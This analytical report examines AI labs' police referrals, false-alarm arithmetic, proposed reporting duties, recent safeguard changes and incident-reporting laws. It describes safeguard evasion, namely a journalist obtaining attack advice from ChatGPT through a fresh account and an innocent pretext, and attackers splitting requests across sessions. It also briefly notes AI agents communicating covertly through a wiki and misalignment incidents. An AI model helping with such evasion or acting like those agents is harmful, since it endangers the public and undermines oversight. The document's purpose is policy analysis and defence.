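Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the more than 200 referrals it made to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 were too many or too few. Bot Mutiny notes that the company gave no breakdown by place or outcome and no figure for an earlier quarter. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are dangerous, that detection has improved, or that staff are referring weaker cases. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. But *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans.

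OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to news reports on two cases. One concerns alleged cyberstalking in Florida. In the other, authorities in Espírito Santo, Brazil, arrested a 36-year-old farmer and accused him of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. Rijo takes the details from a Kyrgyz news site that cites the BBC. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is innocent.

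The arrest was 54 days before 13 August, on about 20 June. OpenAI must have made the referral before then, so this referral can't be one of the 200 the company made from July onwards. The case may still show that referrals can protect people, but it isn't evidence of how the third-quarter referrals turned out.

The lawyer also argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's prompts, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators may misread the prompts, because the meaning of "yes, tell me more" depends on whether it follows a story the user requested or a plan he proposed. The replies would also show whether ChatGPT encouraged him, which matters for judging both his intentions and OpenAI's conduct. A lab that reports a user has some reason to leave out its chatbot's replies, so police should ask for the whole conversation.

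Even complete figures on referrals would be hard to interpret. If police visit someone and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one, or the person may never have intended one. An arrest shows that police took the referral seriously, and a conviction shows that the person committed a crime, but neither shows what would have happened without the referral.

### How rare danger produces false alarms

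Most people who write about violence will never attack anyone, so even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab has one billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning violence. Its software catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.01 percent of everyone else. It would then flag 900 people who are planning violence and about 100,000 who are not.

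| | Users | Share flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning violence | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| Not planning violence | 999,999,000 | 0.01% | About 100,000 |

Only about one in 112 flagged users is planning violence. If the lab reported every flag to the police, officers would investigate about 111 other people for each planner, and they still wouldn't learn about the 100 planners the software missed.

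Human reviewers therefore have to do most of the sorting. Suppose they correctly refer 90 percent of the 900 real planners, which makes 810 people. The value of the referrals then depends on how often the reviewers wrongly refer someone harmless:

| Harmless users wrongly referred | Number of people | Share of all referrals that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 7% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 45% |
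| 0.1% | 100 | 89% |

For nine in ten referrals to be correct, reviewers would have to clear more than 99.9 percent of the harmless users the software flagged. These are the hardest harmless users to clear, because the software has already filtered out everyone who didn't look dangerous. Reviewers usually know nothing about a user beyond what is in the account.

Reviewing 100,900 cases at 15 minutes each would take about 25,000 hours. If that many arrived every month, the lab would need around 160 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" at OpenAI that can't keep up with the disturbing content. A reviewer with only two minutes per case would presumably make more mistakes of both kinds.

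A lab can reduce false alarms by setting its software to flag fewer conversations, but then it misses more people who really are planning a crime. It can also look at more of each user's behavior. OpenAI says its reviewers consider patterns over time, because a single message may seem harmless when the whole conversation does not. This should help reviewers spot someone who returns to the same subject for weeks, but staff also read more of an innocent person's private conversations before clearing that person.

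The arithmetic explains why labs don't refer everyone their software flags, but it doesn't excuse the decision about Van Rootselaar. By the time OpenAI's leaders made it, the software had flagged her and employees had read her conversations and grown alarmed, which put her in a much smaller and more worrying group than the 100,000. If the Wall Street Journal's account is right, some of those employees wanted to call the police.

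A "false" referral can still be useful, because someone who spends days describing murders may need help even if they would never have killed anyone. How much harm a wrong referral does depends on who visits the person and what they do.

### Arguments for a duty to report

OpenAI refers users to the police under its own policy. Eby and others want the law to require labs to do so. One reason is that a conversation with a chatbot is normally visible only to the user and the lab, whereas friends, classmates and strangers can see and report threats posted on social media. If the lab doesn't report warning signs, the police may learn of them only after an attack.

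Labs also have reasons to stay silent. A referral takes staff time, may anger users and draws attention to what the product told them. A source in Canadian law enforcement told Mother Jones that banning Van Rootselaar looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk by sending her to "some alternative chatbot". That source can't know OpenAI's motives, but a ban removes a dangerous user from the lab's view without making anyone else safer. According to the same article, many mass shootings have followed a failure to share information, where relatives, teachers or coworkers each saw part of the danger but nobody combined what they knew.

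Eby argues that companies can't be trusted to choose their own thresholds for reporting users and that all of them should follow one national minimum. Threat assessment specialists told Mother Jones that they had seen urgent cases involving models other than ChatGPT. If one lab refers a certain kind of user to the police and another only bans them, public safety depends on which chatbot the user chose.

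Supporters of a duty to report can point to *Tarasoff*, the 1976 ruling in which California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence may have to take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. The comparison helps their case because therapy is at least as private as a conversation with ChatGPT. But a therapist has professional training, knows the patient and can ask another question before deciding what to do. The duty in *Tarasoff* also concerned an identifiable victim, so a rule closely modeled on it might not have covered a user who described shootings without naming anybody.

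### Objections and replies

The most concrete objection to reporting is that a police visit can frighten a family, humiliate a teenager or lead to force against someone who is mentally ill. OpenAI cited the distress that unnecessary police involvement could cause, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Mother Jones. Michael German, a former FBI agent who works on civil liberties, told the magazine that this kind of monitoring produces "lots of false alarms" and that police have often responded badly to genuine reports. He still thinks labs should be liable when their chatbots encourage harm.

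A referral can go to a *threat assessment team*, which combines mental health and law enforcement expertise, instead of bringing armed officers to the user's door. These teams talk to people who know the user, collect records and then decide how to intervene. Such a team could have compared OpenAI's concerns with what the police knew about Van Rootselaar. But this option works only where a team exists and has time for the case, and a small town may have to rely on whichever officer is on duty.

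Reporting could also discourage people from talking about violent thoughts. Someone frightened by their own anger might tell a chatbot what they would never tell a relative, and the chatbot might persuade them to get help. If they expect the lab to report them to the police, they may keep quiet. Nobody knows how many people this would affect, partly because those who keep quiet leave no chat logs to count.

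OpenAI accepted a version of this argument for suicide in August 2025, when it said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. But Mother Jones describes suicidality as a core factor in many mass shootings, and Van Rootselaar had a history of it. Reviewers who treat self-harm and violence towards others as separate categories could miss people who show signs of both. A sensible rule would be not to report suicidal thoughts to the police by default, but to count them as one more warning sign when the user is also describing attacks on others.

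Offenders might also move to services that nobody monitors, such as models on their own computers. Van Rootselaar used a second ChatGPT account and apparently didn't switch to a private model, which is somewhat reassuring. But investigators are most likely to learn about offenders who used a lab's service, because the lab has logs, so the known cases underrepresent people who avoided such services. Still, many attackers plan badly, and a safeguard that catches only the careless ones can save lives.

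Labs already have little access to some conversations on their own services. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI has more than 9 million users on business plans, whose conversations it largely can't see. One specialist who had handled about half a dozen threat cases involving chatbots said that most concerned possible violence in corporate workplaces. Requiring labs to report what they know would do little about threats from business users, and requiring them to monitor those users' conversations would break the promise of confidentiality that employers pay for.

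Perhaps the strongest objection is that a badly written law would encourage companies to report too many people. If a company faces a large fine for missing an attacker and no penalty for reporting harmless people, it will report anyone it has doubts about. In the invented example, a lab that wanted to avoid any risk of a fine would send the police all 100,900 flags, which might make the 900 real planners harder to find than before.

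A narrower duty would avoid much of this. It could apply only after a trained person has read the conversation and concluded that the user poses a serious risk, whether or not the user has named a date. The law could require the lab to send the full conversation to a specialized team, record its reasons when it decides not to refer a user, and publish how many users it flags, reviews and refers. Police would have to report back on what they found so that reviewers can learn which of their judgments were wrong. Based on the public evidence, this duty would probably have covered Van Rootselaar's case, but it would not have solved the problem of her second account.

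### Proposals in Canada

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canada's government said that "all options are on the table". British Columbia offered to help it draft an online harms law that would include a national standard for AI, CP24 reported in February 2026. An earlier federal bill, the Online Harms Act, had lapsed in January 2025. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes urge ministers to include chatbots for the public in a new version immediately. They cite the shooting and the use of the chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of women and children without their consent.

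These two examples need different rules. A lab can stop its image generator from making fake nudes of people without predicting what any user will do next, so a general duty to make products safe may be enough. A rule on reporting potential attackers needs to set a threshold for reporting, name who receives the report and limit what the police may do with the conversation. A law that only classified chatbots with social media would leave these decisions to the companies or to later regulations.

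A Canadian law would also need a reliable way for a lab in California to get a warning to the right police station. In the Brazilian case, the warning went through the FBI and a ministry before it reached local authorities. At the ministers' request, O'Leary promised direct points of contact with Canadian police so that a warning could arrive faster.

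## Do the findings improve safeguards?

A referral to the police can stop one dangerous user. If investigators also find out why a safeguard failed, the lab may be able to stop others before anyone has to call the police. Getting from a finding to a better safeguard takes five steps:

1. Identify which safeguard failed: refusal, detection, review, ban or referral.
2. Change it.
3. Test the change on the original case and on variants of it.
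4. Count the harmless users whom the change blocks by mistake.
5. Publish the results so that others can check them.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists the company's steps as detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. The list has no step for checking whether a strengthened safeguard works. Anthropic may well test its changes, but outsiders rarely see the results.

A lab that misidentifies the failure will fix the wrong thing. For instance, OpenAI's software had already flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account when the company decided not to refer her to the police, so more sensitive scanning would not have changed that decision.

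### One change, step by step

On the morning of the Florida State University shooting, Phoenix Ikner asked ChatGPT how the country would react to a shooting there, and later asked when the student union was busiest. The second question looks harmless on its own. ChatGPT didn't refuse, probably because it didn't connect the two questions.

On 14 May 2026, OpenAI announced a change that addresses this weakness, though it didn't say the shooting had prompted the change. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model now writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can use them in later conversations if there is a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time. The company also trained ChatGPT to give more weight to warning signs within a single conversation.

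OpenAI could test this on the original case by asking the new version Ikner's questions many times, then varying the campus, the order of the questions and the time between conversations. Its published results come from conversations written to imitate high-risk situations. Safe responses from ChatGPT's default model improved by 52 percent when signs of harm to others were spread over several conversations, and by 16 percent when they appeared within one long conversation.

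OpenAI gives no rates for before and after, and it doesn't say whether 52 percent is a relative increase or a number of percentage points. The difference is large:

| Safe responses before | After, if the increase is relative | After, if it is in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 72% |
| 40% | 61% | 92% |
| 60% | 91% | Impossible |

Still, because no rate can exceed 100 percent, the figure implies that the old rate was at most 66 percent (1/1.52), or at most 48 percent if OpenAI meant percentage points. ChatGPT therefore failed at least a third of these tests before the change. The tests were deliberately difficult, so it presumably did better in ordinary use.

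If the summaries are tied to an account, a user could probably avoid them by opening another, which would start without any. Van Rootselaar had two accounts.

OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without the summaries. This was a weak check for side effects, because most everyday chats contain nothing dangerous to summarize. The people at risk of being wrongly refused are crime novelists, security guards and students writing about Columbine. OpenAI could take conversations that triggered a summary, have reviewers pick out the harmless ones, and count how often ChatGPT later refused those users a reasonable request. The summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, but there could still be a few serious mistakes among them. A summary that wrongly described a novelist's plot as a real plan could affect that person's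 chats until it expired.

The summaries may also be useful evidence in a dispute over what OpenAI could have foreseen, because a dated summary would show what its software had detected before an attack. The summaries expire, so police should mention them in a preservation request.

### What else the labs have changed

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) called its protections "generally effective" while describing several criminals who had got past them. One sold ransomware and seemed unable to write working malware without Claude. ITPro reported that Anthropic banned the account and introduced new ways to detect people generating malware.

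It is hard to tell from later bans whether this helped. Most of the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study of banned attackers had used Claude to develop tools, mainly malware. That could mean the new detection was catching them, or that Claude was still helping them until the detection caught them. A better measure would be how much Claude helped each account before the ban.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, splitting the work across sessions to hide its purpose. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. By the time Anthropic banned it, the group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation tools that didn't need Claude. After this and five related cases, Anthropic launched new *classifiers*, programs that sort requests by risk, for high-yield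 explosives and weapons development.

Attackers' own behavior can be good evidence that a safeguard works. According to the same report, the Chinese lab Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills by collecting its answers as training data. Zhipu gave up after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and its employees switched to an older Claude model and another US lab's model because they judged those safeguards to be weaker. Fable's safeguards evidently hindered the copying, but some of the misuse moved to other models.

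OpenAI has said less about banned users who return. In its April 2026 policy post, it wrote that it may ban a user's other accounts and try to detect and stop new ones, but it did not say how often this succeeds. OpenAI could measure this by banning volunteers and asking them to sign up again with different details. The trial would also need to include innocent people who share a computer with a banned user, because a strict system might lock them out.

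The newest change dates from 30 October 2026. Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and their perpetrators, whatever their reason for asking. It won't reconstruct an attack or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did. It will be able to end a chat with someone who seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may suspend an account after several such chats. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) adds that teenagers will get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even when a question appears harmless.

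The limits on answers about past attacks apply even to details available elsewhere online. After the Las Vegas and Florida attacks, OpenAI had defended ChatGPT's answers by saying the information was public. The positions are compatible, since a company can deny that an answer caused a death and still decide to stop giving such answers. In US federal courts, plaintiffs generally can't use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective, but they can use it to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that.

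| Change | Published evidence that it works | Known outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's malware detection (2025) | No error rates | None |
| Anthropic's weapons classifiers (2026) | No error rates | None |
| OpenAI's detection of returning users | None | None |
| OpenAI's safety summaries (May 2026) | Internal tests without starting rates | None |
| OpenAI's limits on attacks and weapons (October 2026) | Report due in early 2027 | None yet |

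The closest thing to an outside check is a test of ChatGPT's settings for teenagers, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* ran more than 4,000 prompts before the launch and repeated them afterwards on the same kinds of accounts. Some protections held, others failed, and a few got worse. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the testers considered warranted. The comparison can't separate the effects of the new settings from those of anything else OpenAI changed in those weeks, but it is much better evidence than a single test after the launch.

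The Institute also found that accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen settings, even when testers told ChatGPT they were 13. OpenAI says it has since improved its age prediction, but if these accounts still don't switch, the October limits on weapons information won't apply to teenagers who lie about their age. The limits would not have applied to Ikner, who was 20, or to Matthew Livelsberger, who was 37.

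### The Mother Jones test

On 14 April 2026, when OpenAI was saying it had improved its safeguards, a journalist at Mother Jones simulated planning a mass shooting with ChatGPT. The journalist, who has investigated such attacks for 14 years, based the questions on how real attackers had prepared. The journalist hinted strongly at an attack but never stated an intention to kill anyone.

ChatGPT's safeguards worked on the first account. The journalist then opened another in about a minute, and in a conversation of about 20 minutes ChatGPT gave extensive advice on weapons and tactics and a lot of encouragement. It refused at some points, but once answered after the journalist gave an innocent reason for asking. The October limits on past attacks apply whatever reason a user gives, so they may be harder to get around this way, but they also make work somewhat harder for real researchers.

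A threat assessment specialist, who spoke anonymously, reviewed the whole exchange and called the results "very disturbing". The specialist said that many young attackers have mixed feelings about going ahead, and that almost nothing in ChatGPT's answers addressed those doubts.

OpenAI declined to discuss the results or to say whether its software had flagged the account. A spokesperson said the company had a "zero-tolerance policy" on using its tools to assist violence and had "already strengthened" its safeguards.

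The one failure in the test proves that the safeguards could fail badly, but the test can't show how often they failed. If the two accounts are treated as identical trials, one failure in two gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate of about 1 to 99 percent. The trials weren't identical, because the journalist had learned from the first refusals. The test also can't show whether ChatGPT had improved, since nobody had tried the same questions on an earlier version. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, but readers can judge the answers from the published excerpts.

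The test took place a month before the safety summaries were introduced. A new account would have had no summary, but ChatGPT's training to notice warning signs within one conversation might have helped. Somebody should repeat the test with a fixed script, many accounts and a group of harmless users asking similar questions.

### Which incidents must labs report?

Three laws require labs to report some incidents to a government:

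| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of *frontier* models, those trained with the most computing power | Large developers of such models | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
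| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |

The EU's voluntary code of practice for AI labs sets deadlines that define "undue delay". A first report is due within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health. OpenAI has signed the code.

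California's law would almost certainly not require a report if a chatbot advised the gunman in a shooting that killed eight people and injured 25. The law covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. A shooting by someone who asked a chatbot for advice would not meet this requirement, even with 60 victims. The law's other categories concern stolen or altered models, loss of control, and models that deceive their developers.

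The 24-hour deadline also doesn't require a lab to warn the police about a dangerous user, because it applies only to incidents that the law already covers. New York amended its law to follow California's closely, so it probably doesn't require a warning either.

The shooting might well count as a serious incident under the EU's rules. The Act's definition includes incidents in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health. Under the code, a company should report an incident if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model helped cause it. The company doesn't need proof, but it makes the first judgment itself, and it may also be arguing in court that its chatbot made no difference.

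It is also unclear whether a death outside the EU counts. In May 2025, before the duty began, a boy who had used ChatGPT to prepare stabbed three girls at a Finnish school. If the duty had applied then, the attack would have been a good test of it, depending on how seriously the girls were hurt.

The laws are also poorly suited to incidents in which AI agents act on their own. After the attack on Hugging Face, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. When OpenAI's agents used a German wiki to communicate, the case did not clearly count as either a security breach or serious harm under the EU code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

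### OpenAI's voluntary deadlines

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI set itself deadlines for disclosing some cases of model misbehavior. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving other organizations, will take longer. Any employee can flag a suspected case for review, and can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues decide against disclosing it.

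The exception covers the cases where speed matters most. The intrusion into Australian government systems, whose victims waited more than two months for a warning, would probably go on the slow track.

The deadlines also can't shorten the time it takes to notice a problem. Fried and Sabin date the earliest of six newly disclosed incidents to October 2025, but OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company observed all six in the previous six months. Both can be right if OpenAI didn't notice the October incident until March 2026 or later.

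Crimes by users fall outside the framework. For violence, the public will have to wait for OpenAI's six-monthly Community Safety Report.

### Lessons from air accidents

Aviation has a well-tested system for turning investigations into safety changes. Under international rules, air accident investigations are meant only to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board is independent of the airlines, the manufacturers and the aviation regulator. It can subpoena records and publishes its findings and recommendations. Manufacturers take part because they know the aircraft, but the board draws the conclusions.

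Independence and compelled access would also work well for AI investigations. At present, outsiders who investigate a lab mostly see what it agrees to show them. In a September letter to OpenAI's chief executive, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote of "reports that OpenAI restricted independent auditing" of its agents' misconduct. A board with subpoena power could obtain the flagged conversations, the reviewers' notes and the tests of each fix. If an offender had used several chatbots, the board could also collect records from every lab concerned.

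A safety investigation can run alongside a criminal one, so the no-blame principle may still suit shootings and fraud, even though someone is to blame. In the United States, the FBI takes the lead when a crash appears to be a deliberate crime, but France ran both kinds of investigation after a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed an airliner in the French Alps in 2015, killing all 150 people on board. French safety investigators left the question of guilt to the prosecutors and asked why nobody had stopped him from flying. Doctors had known he was ill but hadn't told the authorities, so the investigators recommended clearer rules on when doctors should break confidentiality. OpenAI's staff faced much the same choice when deciding whether to tell the authorities about Van Rootselaar.

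US law also keeps the accident board's conclusions out of suits for damages, which makes it easier for companies and their employees to be frank. Plaintiffs can still use the underlying facts and records. An AI law could make the same distinction, since victims of an AI-assisted attack might otherwise fear losing their best evidence.

A bigger problem is that recommendations may come too late. Aircraft of one design fly for decades, so a recommendation made a year after a crash can still protect passengers, but an AI lab may have replaced its model several times by then. An AI investigation board would need to issue early findings and have the power to make labs preserve the old model for testing. It would also miss many cases, because a criminal's use of a chatbot, unlike a plane crash, often isn't obvious.

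### What a report should contain

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, sets out what investigators need to know when an agent causes harm. It divides the possible causes into three types, which fit the UK AI Security Institute's accident with Claude Mythos 5 quite well:

| Type of cause | Question | In the Mythos 5 incident |
|---|---|---|
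| System | Did the model's training, design or safeguards contribute? | The Institute had turned off some safeguards |
| Context | Did its instructions, inputs or surroundings contribute? | The test had internet access |
| Cognitive | Did the agent misunderstand something? | The model inferred that a human programmer was an AI |

To tell these causes apart, investigators need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system, access to the system, and information about its tools. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the companies that deploy agents keep this material and provide it on request, because public sources usually leave out the most useful parts, such as the chain of thought.

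When a person committed the crime, a report also needs to cover that person's skills, searches and other sources of help. The police usually hold this information and the AI lab holds the logs, so neither can write a complete report alone.

### How much should the public see?

A detailed report can teach imitators how to get dangerous answers, and it can give attackers the attention some of them want. The Mother Jones journalist worried about providing "a kind of roadmap" but published long excerpts, partly because anyone could already try the same thing. That argument is only partly convincing, because an imitator would still have to think of the questions. Without any excerpts, readers would have had to choose between the journalist's word and OpenAI's, but a few short ones would probably have been enough to avoid that.

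Anthropic took a safer approach in its study of banned accounts by publishing patterns across many cases. These patterns show defenders which techniques are common without reproducing anyone's conversation, but they are less useful for checking a particular claim, such as whether a chatbot helped one attacker choose a target.

Labs could publish more about their safeguards without much danger. They could report which safeguard failed, how often it failed before and after it was changed, and how many harmless users it now blocks, since these details would be of little use to an attacker. They could share the exact wording that got past the safeguard, and the technical answers that followed, with independent examiners and with other labs whose models may have the same weakness.

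Some of that detail could come out later. Security researchers often give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly, and the deadline discourages the maker from ignoring it. A lab can fix a model on its own servers in that time but can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so the most dangerous details about downloadable models may have to stay private for much longer.
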